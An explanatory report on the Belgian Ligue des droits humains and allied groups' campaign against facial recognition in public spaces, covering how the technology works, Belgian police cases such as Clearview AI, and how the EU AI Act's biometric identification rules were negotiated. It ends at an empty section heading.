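# The Ligue des droits humains and biometric surveillance in the EU AI Act

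## The organisations, the technology and the law

The Ligue des droits humains (LDH) is a human rights organisation in French-speaking Belgium. With Belgian and European partners, it has campaigned for a full ban on identifying people in public spaces by their faces and other bodily features. From 2021 the campaign centred on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The version the EU adopted in 2024 forbids most live facial recognition by police in public spaces, with exceptions that each member state may choose to use.

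### The Ligue, the Liga and the European campaign

The Ligue was founded in 1901 and works on human rights generally, not just technology. Its profile in the Belgian rule-of-law report from Liberties (2026), a network of national civil liberties groups, lists privacy near the end of its areas of work, which also include young people, prisoners, migrants and refugees, access to justice and the rights of psychiatric patients. The Ligue educates the public, trains adults and lobbies politicians. It belongs to the International Federation for Human Rights, which has about 200 member leagues.

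The Ligue also goes to court, often against the Belgian state. Its annual report for 2021, *État des droits humains en Belgique* (2022), lists a series of lawsuits alongside more than 30 training sessions and workshops that year. In April 2021, in a case the Ligue had brought, Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled part of a law on retaining communications metadata, meaning the time, length and location of people's calls and messages but not their content. The court held that general and indiscriminate surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Ligue would also object to facial recognition because it involves watching everybody in order to find a few people, though the 2021 case did not concern cameras.

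The Ligue does not always win these cases. In *Arrêt 119/2025* (2025), the Cour constitutionnelle (Constitutional Court) rejected most of its challenge to a reform of the Belgian data protection authority and upheld a small part. The Ligue and a children's rights organisation also asked the court to annul a law on sharing personal data about extremists and people with terrorism convictions (Cour constitutionnelle, 2026).

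The Ligue has a Dutch-speaking counterpart, the Liga voor Mensenrechten, which works in Flanders and Brussels. In EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2020), the Liga traced both organisations to a single Belgian league founded in 1901 in response to the Dreyfus affair in France. That league suspended its work during both world wars, resumed in 1954 on the initiative of a group of Brussels lawyers, and split along language lines in the late 1970s, as Belgium was becoming a federal state. The two leagues have been independent since then but cooperate on federal matters, and in 2020 they were about to move into a shared house in Brussels. In 2021 they won a first-instance judgment that Belgium's Covid restrictions lacked a sufficient legal basis, but the court of appeal overturned it two months later. Police Watch, the Ligue's observatory of police violence, became a joint national project the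 same year. The two leagues and the civil liberties group Statewatch also spent two years investigating software intended to predict crime, then called for a ban on its use in law enforcement, as Statewatch reported in *Belgium*.

After the split, the French-speaking half was called the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the same name as the much better-known French organisation. The Belgian Ligue has since renamed itself the Ligue des droits humains, but both organisations still use the initials LDH, and both have supported the campaign against facial recognition.

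The main organisation at the European level is European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than 50 non-governmental organisations with an office in Brussels. EDRi's *Our Network*, in a copy from September 2026, lists the Liga as a full member, with a vote at the general assembly and a say in EDRi's political positions. It does not list the Ligue, even in the looser categories of affiliate and observer.

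The Ligue is linked to EDRi through Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that EDRi leads. In February 2021, the coalition launched a European citizens' initiative calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance (EDRi, *Une ICE pour un avenir sans surveillance biométrique de masse*, 2021). The Commission must respond to a petition of this kind if a million people sign it. "Biometric mass surveillance" is the campaigners' term, not a legal category in the Act. Reclaim Your Face uses it in *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) to mean any untargeted or arbitrarily targeted method of watching people through their biometric data. The same page lists the Belgian and French leagues as separate campaign partners. It does not list the Liga by name, although the Liga belongs to EDRi.

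In March 2023 eight Brussels organisations, including both Belgian leagues, started a regional offshoot called Protect My Face, with a petition to the Brussels Parliament. EDRi welcomed it in *Protect My Face* (2023), describing the Liga as an EDRi member and the Ligue as a Reclaim Your Face partner, and wrote that they had worked together on the issue for many years. The organisations therefore shared a general aim, but a detailed EDRi commentary on a draft of the AI Act is evidence of EDRi's views and cannot simply be attributed to the Ligue.

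### How facial recognition works

A facial recognition system needs cameras, software and a database of biometric data (Matthys, 2025). Lola Matthys wrote *La reconnaissance faciale à l'épreuve de l'AI Act*, her law thesis at the Université catholique de Louvain, as part of a human rights clinic, after the Ligue had expressed concern about the technology. She says she aimed to substantiate those concerns while keeping an independent view. For the technical part, she relies largely on the French data protection authority.

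Facial recognition software connected to a camera above a shopping street first finds the faces in the picture and crops them out. It then converts each face into a template, a list of numbers that reflects its features. In current systems a neural network does the conversion, and the list often has several hundred entries. Developers train the network on large collections of photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

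The police supply a watchlist, for instance of people with an arrest warrant against them. Their photographs go through the same conversion, so that the software compares templates with templates. Call the template of a passer-by *x* and the templates on the watchlist *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. For every entry the software calculates a similarity score *s*(*x*, *y*ᵢ). It raises an alert if the best score reaches a threshold *t* that somebody has fixed in advance:

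max *s*(*x*, *y*ᵢ) ≥ *t*

An officer can then look at the two pictures side by side and decide whether to send a patrol. Matthys stresses that the comparison yields a degree of likelihood, which the system treats as a match once it passes the threshold.

Raising the threshold makes the software flag fewer strangers who merely look like a wanted person, but it also misses more of the people on the list, especially in poor light or when they turn their heads. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

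Even a very accurate system can regularly send police after the wrong person if it scans a large crowd. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a single comparison between two different people has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false match. If the watchlist has 1,000 names and 20,000 people walk past the camera in a day, the system makes 20 million comparisons and produces, on average, 20 false matches, even if nobody on the watchlist walks past. Doubling either the watchlist or the number of passers-by doubles the expected number of false matches.

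Unlocking a phone with one's face also relies on a template, but it is a different operation. The phone checks only whether the face in front of it matches its owner's. Engineers call this one-to-one comparison verification or authentication. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the system searches a database to find out who somebody is. The AI Act distinguishes between the two. *Recital 17*, on the European Commission's website, is one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, and it excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm a person's identity for access to a service, a device or a building. The stated reason is that these systems are likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights, whereas remote identification can process the data of large numbers of people without their active involvement.

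### Real-time and retrospective identification

The binding definitions are in Article 3 of the Act, which Springlex reproduces in *Article 3 Definitions* (2024). A remote biometric identification system is an AI system for identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with data in a reference database. These systems usually recognise people by their faces, but the definition also covers recognising them by the way they walk.

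A remote biometric identification system counts as real-time if capture, comparison and identification all take place without a significant delay. Short delays are included so that nobody can escape the rules on real-time use by briefly holding back the pictures. Article 3 defines retrospective, or "post", identification only as remote biometric identification that is not real-time. Under Recital 17, real-time systems use live or near-live material, while retrospective ones use pictures or video that existed before the system was used on the people concerned.

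The same footage, and possibly the same software, can be used for both real-time and retrospective identification. Suppose a street camera films a man crossing a square in Brussels on a Tuesday. If the police have connected the camera to a watchlist and get an alert while he is still crossing, that is real-time identification. If the camera only records, and on Friday a detective investigating a theft on the square runs the man's face from the recording against a database of police photographs, that is retrospective identification.

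If the police held the live pictures for two minutes before running the search, they would still be using a real-time system, since the Act rules out evasion through minor delays. An hour's delay is harder to classify because neither Article 3 nor Recital 17 specifies how many minutes make a delay significant, and by then the man might be home or still nearby. The classification matters because the Act's general prohibition on police use in publicly accessible spaces concerns real-time systems, as Verfassungsblog explains in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024). Retrospective systems come under separate rules.

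### How the AI Act became law

The AI Act is a regulation, the type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal and sends it to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments. Parliament and the Council each form a position, usually with many amendments. Their negotiators then work out a common text in trilogues, closed meetings that the Commission also joins. Both institutions must approve that text before it becomes law.

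*Proposition de loi insérant un nouvel article dans le Code d'instruction criminelle* (Van Tigchelt, 2024), a Belgian bill to let police use the Act's exceptions, describes who did the preparatory work on the Act inside each EU institution, from a viewpoint sympathetic to law enforcement. The Commission had designed the Act as a law for all sectors, so the Council gave the file to its working party on telecommunications and the information society. In Parliament, the committee on the internal market and consumer protection shared it with the committee on civil liberties. The Council's justice and home affairs branch, which one would expect to handle police matters, joined too late to obtain a separate law for its own field. Paul Van Tigchelt, the member of the Belgian parliament who introduced the bill, counts live identification among the most controversial questions of the trilogues.

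The AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to publication. Most of the negotiation dates below come from Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*, and those from July 2024 onwards come from Van Tigchelt's bill.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The Commission presents its proposal |
| December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
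| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement after three days of talks |
| February 2024 | Negotiators settle the technical details |
| March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text |
| May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act in its Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
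| 2 February 2025 | The prohibitions begin to apply |

Entry into force had little immediate effect, because the Act's provisions apply in stages. The general provisions and the prohibitions in Article 5 applied first, from 2 February 2025. Under Article 5, a member state that wants its police to use real-time identification within the permitted exceptions must first pass a national law, and it may adopt stricter rules instead. The Belgian organisations therefore had a reason to continue at home after the EU negotiations ended. Shortly before the February date, the Ligue and the Liga jointly called for a complete ban on real-time facial recognition in Belgium, as The Brussels Times reported in *'Unacceptable risk'* (2025).

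## What the Ligue and its partners demanded, and why

The Ligue's January 2025 appeal concerned real-time facial recognition. In May 2022 it had signed a letter that made a much wider demand. The letter came from 53 organisations and was addressed to the members of the European Parliament, who were then preparing their amendments to the AI Act (Reclaim Your Face, *Members of the European Parliament*, 2022).

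### What a full ban would cover

The signatories wanted the Act to prohibit all remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. The Commission's proposal already restricted live use by police. In their letter, the signatories asked Parliament to extend the prohibition to private users and recorded material, and to delete every exception. Under their proposed ban, a supermarket could not have scanned its customers for known shoplifters, and police could not have run a face from last week's station footage through a database or searched a crowd live for a missing child.

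Unlocking a phone and passing through an ePassport gate would have stayed legal. To mark the boundary, the signatories proposed defining a camera as "remote" if it is far enough away to scan several people and could identify some of them without their knowledge. A sign warning people about the camera would make no difference. In softer terms, the letter also called for an end to "discriminatory or manipulative" sorting of people by their biometric features, and asked Parliament to deal properly with the risks of software said to recognise emotions.

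The citizens' initiative of February 2021 had used looser wording. EDRi's announcement, published by EUbusiness as *EDRi network launches public initiative against biometric mass surveillance* (2021), called on the Commission to end "indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted uses" of biometric data that can lead to mass surveillance. In its appeal for signatures, *Reclaim Your Face*, the campaign partner AlgorithmWatch was concerned with both governments and corporations.

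The scope of "indiscriminate" is unclear. When police scan a station for one named kidnapper, they are looking for a single person, but the cameras capture everyone. The Organe de contrôle de l'information policière, the Belgian body that supervises how police handle data, calls such a search untargeted because it captures the faces of an undifferentiated group. It calls a search targeted when police start from a suspect's picture and look for that face in stored images. Under these definitions, the ban proposed in the initiative would have covered live watchlist searches but perhaps not searches of stored footage for a suspect, while the ban demanded in the 2022 letter would have covered both.

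The campaign needed a million signatures from at least seven countries within a year. In May 2022 it had just over 70,000, and the signing period has since ended.

The Ligue is documented as a partner in the European demand and a co-signatory to it. The French league, a separate organisation, signed the 2022 letter, as did EDRi, but the Liga did not sign under its own name. In September 2023 the Ligue was again one of many signatories, this time to Statewatch's *Global call to stop facial recognition surveillance*. These signatures show that the Ligue accepted the demand, but not that it wrote the arguments.

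| Text | The Ligue's part | What it would end | Whose use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens' initiative, 2021 | Partner in the campaign behind it | Indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of biometric data | Governments and companies |
| Letter to Parliament, May 2022 | One of 53 signatories | All remote identification in publicly accessible spaces, live or recorded, without exceptions | Public and private |
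| Protect My Face petition, March 2023 | One of eight founders | Facial recognition in public places and for identification | Not specified |

### Protect My Face and the Belgian police cases

The Ligue had a larger role in Brussels, where it coordinated the Protect My Face petition. Launched three months before the European Parliament's vote of June 2023, the petition asked the Brussels Parliament to ban facial recognition in public places and for identification purposes, and to give the eight organisations a hearing. EDRi's announcement dates from the launch, so it includes no signature total or parliamentary response. As evidence that the problem already existed in Belgium, the announcement cited facial recognition at Brussels Airport in Zaventem in 2017 and 2019, and police searches with the American application Clearview AI.

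In 2019 the head of the federal police, Commissioner General De Mesmaeker, wanted facial recognition cameras at Brussels Airport "as quickly as possible", according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels Airport to be equipped with facial recognition cameras*. The oversight body opened an inquiry after reports that the police had no legal basis for them. The police replied that they already had one and needed no new legislation (The Brussels Times' *Inquiry into investigation project for zaventerns facial recognition cameras*). The law at the time let them use smart cameras but not put the footage into a database, and they said they would work without one. The oversight body disagreed and ordered them to stop using the system.

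The Clearview case is better documented. Clearview has collected more than ten billion pictures of faces from websites and social media. A police officer uploads a photograph, and the application returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. Belgian officers from a unit investigating child abuse first tried it in October 2019, at a victim identification meeting organised by Europol, the EU police agency. They went on using trial accounts until 10 February 2020.

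In March 2020, after press reports about Clearview, the oversight body asked the police whether they used facial recognition. The police answered in May that the federal police, at organisational level, knew of no such use. But the unit's leadership had known since at least 7 November 2019. The truth came out only after the news site BuzzFeed reported in August 2021 that Belgian police had run between 100 and 500 searches. Clearview put the number at 78. The commissioner general denied deliberate concealment and blamed a combination of circumstances.

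The oversight body presented its findings to a parliamentary committee in March 2022, at a hearing that Chanson (2022) recorded for the committee in *Enquête de contrôle de l'Organe de contrôle de l'information policière*. The officers reported no useful result for any Belgian investigation, but the oversight body could not check this because the police databases held no log of the searches. It ruled the searches unlawful because the police had sent photographs to a private company outside the EU without a legal basis. Such files can include pictures of victims and witnesses as well as suspects. The oversight body ordered the federal police to press Clearview to delete the photographs and templates, and warned that any future use would be illegal.

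EDRi wrote that the police had used Clearview "despite a warning" from the oversight body. The warning about Clearview dates from February 2022, two years after the last known search, so EDRi presumably meant an earlier warning, perhaps about the airport.

The two cases fit the petition imperfectly. Both involved the federal police, and the airport is in Flanders, outside the Brussels Region. A regional ban might have had more effect on cameras run by Brussels bodies. Matthys notes that others besides the police, including the public transport company STIB, own cameras in the capital's public spaces. The Clearview searches had nothing to do with street cameras. They fall under the petition's words "for identification purposes", but probably not under the 2022 letter, which was about publicly accessible spaces.

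### Scanning everyone to find a few

The 2022 signatories' main objection was that remote identification treats everyone as a suspect. Nearly all the people whose faces the software scans have given police no reason to check them.

Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, says police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months in 2026. They made 122 arrests and located ten people for welfare checks. That is roughly 11,300 scans for each arrest and 138,000 for each welfare check. Civil Liberties Australia objected that the police had scanned people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever".

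The police can fairly reply that ten people whom officers were worried about is not a trivial result. The Australian police also say that they pixelated the faces of people who were not on the list in real time and deleted the images immediately. De Mesmaeker said in 2019 that cameras he had seen at São Paulo airport picked out people with a police record, so a hundred officers did not need to pull people out of the queues at random. Random checks also affect people whom nobody suspects, and they take longer and embarrass people more than a scan that nobody notices.

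Deletion, however, comes after the comparison, and the Organe de contrôle de l'information policière regards converting a face into a template as processing of biometric data even before any comparison. Judicial control is also limited. A judge can decide whom the police may look for, where and for how long, and this can keep scanning rare. But the judge has no grounds for suspicion to assess for the thousands of other people who walk past. People who think the state needs such grounds before it checks someone's identity will still object to a brief, well-supervised scan, while those who care mainly about the consequences for passers-by may find it acceptable.

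### Staying away from protests

The signatories also argued that people will avoid demonstrations if the authorities can identify everyone who attends. They cited Russia, Serbia and Hong Kong, where they said the technology, or even the fear of it, had helped suppress protesters and political opponents. These examples show what a government can do with the technology, but not how many people would stay at home in a country like Belgium, where courts can overrule the police.

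Opinion polls are only a partial substitute, because a person can worry about cameras and still go on a march. Jaffer (2026) reported in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* that most Londoners have concerns about live facial recognition, including errors, racial bias, privacy and surveillance. De Mesmaeker thought, without offering any measurement, that Belgians understood the use of ordinary surveillance cameras and had "learned to live with their presence", though he added that respect for privacy remained a right.

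Governments could answer the objection by keeping live identification away from demonstrations, or by leaving the decision to a judge. The Australian police worked from marked vehicles in designated areas, so people at least had a chance to notice. Such precautions help little if the police can record a demonstration and identify the participants a week later. That is a reason for the campaign to insist on covering recorded footage, and the wide scope of its demand seems to me easier to defend than its refusal of every exception.

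### False alerts and who bears them

The 2022 letter referred to people whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel article *Will facial recognition cameras soon be everywhere in public spaces* mentions Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police shot dead in 2005 after mistaking him for a terrorist. Human officers made that mistake, so the case shows how badly a wrong identification can end but is not evidence of how reliable the software is.

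The usual reply is that the software has improved. How much this helps depends on the number of wanted people in the crowd. Let *n* people pass a camera, of whom *w* are on the watchlist. The system recognises a fraction *h* of those *w* people and raises a false alert for a fraction *f* of everybody else. The expected share of alerts that are correct is then

*wh* / (*wh* + (*n* − *w*)*f*)

The invented system from the previous section, with a one-in-a-million chance of error per comparison and 1,000 names on the list, has an *f* of about one in 1,000 for each passer-by. If 100,000 people pass its camera in a station, ten of them on the list, and it recognises nine of the ten, it will produce nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Only about one alert in twelve would be right, so officers who trusted the alerts would mostly stop the wrong people.

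If the system were a hundred times better at rejecting strangers, it would still find nine of the ten people on the list but raise only about one false alert, so nine alerts in ten would be right. But if nobody on the list passes the camera, every alert is false, however good the software is.

British Transport Police tested live facial recognition at London railway stations for six months, scanning more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the test produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. According to Rahouadj (2026), in *Reconnaissance faciale*, the false match was the only alert. The error rate was therefore below 0.0002 per cent of faces scanned, but 100 per cent of alerts. These figures don't show whether hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras or whether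 the system missed them, which a high match threshold would make more likely. The force had already announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* that it would extend the trial to the Underground.

The Australian results were much better for the police, who counted nine false alerts. They divided nine by the number of faces scanned to get an error rate of 0.00065 per cent, a calculation that Civil Liberties Australia disputes. Bot Mutiny reports that the alerts also led officers to 146 registered sex offenders. Together with the arrests and welfare checks, that makes 278 outcomes. If each came from a separate correct alert, about 3 per cent of the alerts were false. Each false alert led to an encounter with an officer, but the police commissioner said none led to an arrest or a complaint.

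A false-alert rate this low rebuts much of the argument from error, at least where an officer checks the match before acting, but it does not address the objection to scanning everyone. In the station example, the improved system cuts false alerts from about 100 to one but still scans all 100,000 people. Even a perfect system would have to scan everyone, since it can rule out a passer-by only by comparing their face with the list. Greater accuracy could even lead to more scanning, because police would have one less practical reason to limit it.

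EDRi argued that biometric mass surveillance does more damage to racialised people, queer people, homeless people and other minorities. This part of the campaign's case is harder to settle, because nine false alerts are too few to show whether errors fall more heavily on one group. Even software that was equally accurate for every group could affect people unequally if police put more members of one group on the watchlist or parked their camera vans mainly in certain neighbourhoods.

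### Uses that expand

The last main argument is that cameras installed for one purpose will end up serving others. VUB calls this "function creep" and states that surveillance technologies in Belgium have already been put to new uses without clear oversight. Much of the equipment is in place. Matthys recounts that Brussels acquired its first public surveillance cameras in the early 1990s and has added more in stages since. Where the existing cameras are good enough, introducing facial recognition mostly means adding software and a watchlist. The watchlist can grow too. The Australian police's encounters with registered sex offenders suggest that their list included people they did not intend to arrest.

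Supporters of the technology answer that a precise law can stop this. At the 2022 hearing, Yngvild Ingels of the Flemish nationalist party N-VA suggested a legal framework for police to test new tools under the oversight body's supervision. The later Belgian bill to permit live identification also relies on legal limits. Its summary, in the papers of the Chambre des représentants de Belgique, refers to the strict conditions of the AI Act. Julie Chanson had proposed a middle course in June 2020, a resolution for a three-year moratorium on facial recognition in security cameras. The Chambre was still discussing the idea when the 53 organisations wrote their letter.

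In its Clearview findings, the oversight body recommended that any law authorising facial recognition be clear and foreseeable, with rules on security and transparency. It did not call for a permanent ban. It objected at Zaventem and in the Clearview case that no such law existed, and parliament could in principle remove that objection by passing one. The Belgian cases are therefore weaker evidence for a full ban than the campaign suggested.

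The Clearview searches count against relying on judicial control alone, because a judge can only rule on searches that police disclose, and these left no trace in the police databases. The oversight body asked the right question within weeks of the last search but received a wrong answer, which was corrected only after a journalist published the story.

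## How the ban was narrowed from 2021 to 2024

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 banned live identification by police, with exceptions. The Council widened the exceptions, Parliament deleted them, and the negotiators put them back in a tighter form. The final Act is stricter on live police use than the proposal that the campaign first attacked, though much weaker than the text Parliament adopted in June 2023. Parliament lost most of what it had added on recorded footage.

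### Four versions of the rule

| Text | Live use by police | Retrospective use | Private use | Who authorises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission, April 2021 | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed as high-risk | Outside the ban | A judge or independent administrative authority; in emergencies, police may ask afterwards |
| Council, December 2022 | Banned, with wider exceptions | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | The same, but in emergencies police must ask without undue delay |
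| Parliament, June 2023 | Banned without exceptions | Banned, except for police searches tied to a serious crime | Banned, live or recorded | A judge, in advance, for recorded footage only |
| Final Act, 2024 | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed as high-risk, with special rules for police | Outside the ban | Live: a judge or independent administrative authority, with a 24-hour emergency route. Recorded: a judicial or administrative authority, within 48 hours, but not for a first identification |

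The Commission accepted part of the campaign's reasoning. Its proposal acknowledged that live identification can "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling, according to excerpts in *Facial Recognition* (2021), a set of workshop materials from the law professor Theodore Christakis. The proposal still let police use live identification to search for potential victims of crime, including missing children, to prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to look for suspects. Police could look for suspects in any of the 32 categories of offence used for the European arrest warrant, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The list included murder and terrorism, but also swindling, product piracy and the forgery of official documents.

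EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) objected that the proposal would have allowed cameras on every street to look for smugglers of exotic plants. Trafficking in endangered plants was on the list of offences, but "every street" is harder to defend, since the proposal required authorisation for each use and limits in time and space.

The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. Its changes appear in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note that prints the institutions' texts side by side. The Council added threats to health and critical infrastructure to the exceptions, no longer required a threat to be imminent, and allowed use for further offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years. It also excluded national security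 from the Act's scope, as Pingen noted in a summary for the legal journal eucrim. It was stricter than the Commission on emergencies, requiring police who had started without permission to stop immediately if the authority refused it.

### What Parliament voted for

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The position deleted all three exceptions for live identification. It also deleted the words "for the purpose of law enforcement", which extended the ban to shops, stadiums and anyone else scanning people in publicly accessible places.

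Parliament wrote a separate ban for recorded footage of such places, with one exception. Police could run a search if they had "pre-judicial authorisation", evidently meaning a judge's permission in advance, and if the search was strictly necessary, targeted and connected to a specific serious offence that had already taken place. The offence had to be of a kind named in Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers terrorism, human trafficking, sexual exploitation of women and children, drug and arms trafficking, money laundering, corruption, counterfeiting of means of payment, computer crime and organised crime. Murder as such is not on the list, so police with a clear picture of a killer who had acted alone might have been unable to run it through a database.

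Parliament's position was close to what the 53 organisations had asked for in May 2022, apart from the police exception for recordings, which disappointed EDRi. Dragoş Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Agence Europe (*AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*) that the result was balanced because police could use the technology with the courts' explicit authorisation, but the exception covered only recorded footage.

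The 499 votes were for the whole Act and overstate the support for these bans. Members voted separately on several of the biometric provisions, and EDRi counted majorities of 38 to 94 votes. The centre-right European People's Party, which had tried to restore the Commission's exceptions, lost those votes but mostly supported the final report. Parliament's negotiators therefore had a clear mandate, but the largest political group disagreed with them on the point the governments cared about most.

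### The trade in the trilogue

The first trilogue took place on the evening of the vote. After the fourth, in October, the negotiators still had not agreed on the prohibitions. In November, Parliament was seriously considering a trade, according to a Euractiv report relayed in Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. Parliament would accept limited live identification by police in return for bans on building face databases by scraping the internet, on inferring traits such as sexuality from biometric data, and on emotion recognition at work and in education.

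Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a similar bargain to the other governments on 24 November. In a note published by the Council of the European Union, it described the member states' flexibility on this subject as very limited. It suggested accepting some of Parliament's new bans in reduced form and moving retrospective identification from the prohibited practices to the high-risk ones, which are legal but subject to duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. For live searches, the presidency offered more safeguards, a threshold of four years instead of three and a list of 13 offences instead of 32.

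The final talks began on 6 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that police use of biometric identification was still among the open points after 32 hours. A Council text from those talks, which Henning published in *The Member States' Wish List*, listed 19 offences: the original 13 plus arson, sabotage, computer crime, environmental crime, armed robbery and trafficking in cultural goods. Tudorache reportedly backed the Council's demands for a time, while Brando Benifei, the other lead negotiator, opposed them.

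Parliament won the ban on untargeted scraping, a real gain after the Clearview affair, and partial bans on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. It gave up the complete ban on live identification. For recorded footage, Henning described a compromise that let police search for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime.

Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the European Parliament, complained that the written text, drawn up by 22 December, let police use retrospective facial recognition without court approval. In Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker*, she said this had not been part of the deal and called the result an "attack on civil rights".

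Parts of that complaint also apply to the final Act, which covers people suspected or convicted of any criminal offence, not just a serious one. An administrative authority may give permission instead of a court, and police need no permission to identify a potential suspect for the first time. Hahn's remark is too strong if applied to the whole Act, since other searches for suspects do require authorisation.

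Belgium took over the Council presidency in January 2024 and chaired the remaining work, including the recitals. The text Hahn objected to dates from the Spanish presidency, so the complaint is not evidence that the Belgian government weakened the deal. Parliament approved the Act in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

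### Live identification by police

Police can use the exceptions only under a national law, so the ban applies in full in a member state that has not passed one. A state that legislates must specify the purposes and offences it allows, regulate requests and supervision, and notify the Commission within 30 days. Its law may be stricter than the Act, for example by permitting only searches for missing persons. These rules are in Article 5, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

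Each use must be strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or finding missing persons
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable
- locating or identifying a person suspected of an offence in Annex II

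The law nearly omitted missing people. The Commission had mentioned missing children, but neither the presidency's November draft nor the Council text from the December talks did. The final wording covers missing people of any age, whether or not anybody suspects a crime.

Annex II, which SpringLex reproduces, has 16 entries: terrorism; human trafficking; sexual exploitation of children; trafficking in drugs, in weapons and in nuclear materials; murder and grievous bodily injury; the organ trade; kidnapping; crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court; hijacking of aircraft or ships; rape; environmental crime; organised or armed robbery; sabotage; and participation in a criminal organisation involved in any of these. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, so a suspect who would probably get six months can still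 qualify. The threshold doesn't apply to the other two purposes.

Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". The Act sets no maximum length for a watchlist, but this wording makes it hard to justify scanning passers-by against a list of everyone with an outstanding warrant.

Before the search, the police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, an analysis of whom the system could harm and how, and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency they may postpone the registration but not the assessment. The Council text from December would have let them postpone both.

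Police then send a reasoned request to a judge or to an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. That authority must have objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate, and must limit the period, area and people sought to what is strictly necessary. If there is no time for this, police may start immediately but must request authorisation without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all data and results.

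No decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may be based solely on the system's output. The police must report every use to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act at national level, and to the data protection authority, but these reports leave out sensitive operational data. Both authorities report to the Commission each year, and the Commission publishes aggregated figures. The public will therefore learn roughly how often the police use live identification, but may not learn where or against whom.

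### Recorded footage

Article 26(10), which appears in full on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets the rules for retrospective identification. Police looking for a suspect or convicted person must obtain authorisation in advance or request it within 48 hours. The authorisation may come from a judicial or administrative authority, provided that its decisions are binding and a court can review them. The rules don't list eligible offences or set a minimum sentence, so police can seek authorisation for offences as minor as bicycle theft.

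The detective in the earlier example, who checks a man's face from Tuesday's footage on Friday, may not need authorisation. Article 26(10) exempts the "initial identification of a potential suspect", as long as the police rely on verifiable facts directly connected to the offence. The search seems to fit if the recording shows the man taking something, but probably does not if he merely crossed the square around the time of the theft. The exemption no longer applies once the detective has a name and wants to trace the man through other recordings.

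Police may not search recordings in an untargeted way, without any link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person. They must document each use in the police file and report annually. If the authority refuses permission, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. As with live identification, states may adopt stricter rules, but the AI Act doesn't require a special national law before police start. Data protection law still applies and may require a legal basis.

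These rules, which are part of the Act's high-risk provisions, do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 26 will apply to biometric systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The amendments added bans on certain AI-generated sexual images to Article 5 but did not change the substance of its rules on live identification. The ban on most live searches by police will therefore have been in force for almost three years before the Act's safeguards for searches of recordings apply.

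### National security and private users

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of body uses them. The Council text from December had excluded only military and defence systems in this sentence and had separately left national security to the member states. The final version still leaves national security to the member states but also adds it to the exclusion. An intelligence service could therefore run live facial recognition in a station purely for counter-espionage without following Article 5.

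The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If police also used the same cameras to find robbery suspects, Article 5 would apply to those searches. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission's guidelines call for a narrow reading. Terrorism remains a difficult case because preventing an attack is both a permitted police purpose under Article 5 and a common reason for invoking national security.

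The ban on live identification does not apply to private companies unless they act on behalf of the police. A supermarket that scans customers for people it has previously caught stealing does not violate Article 5, though it would have violated Parliament's version. It must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which prohibits processing biometric data to identify people unless a specific exception applies. The ban on untargeted scraping of face pictures covers both companies and public bodies.

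### A missing child in a Brussels station

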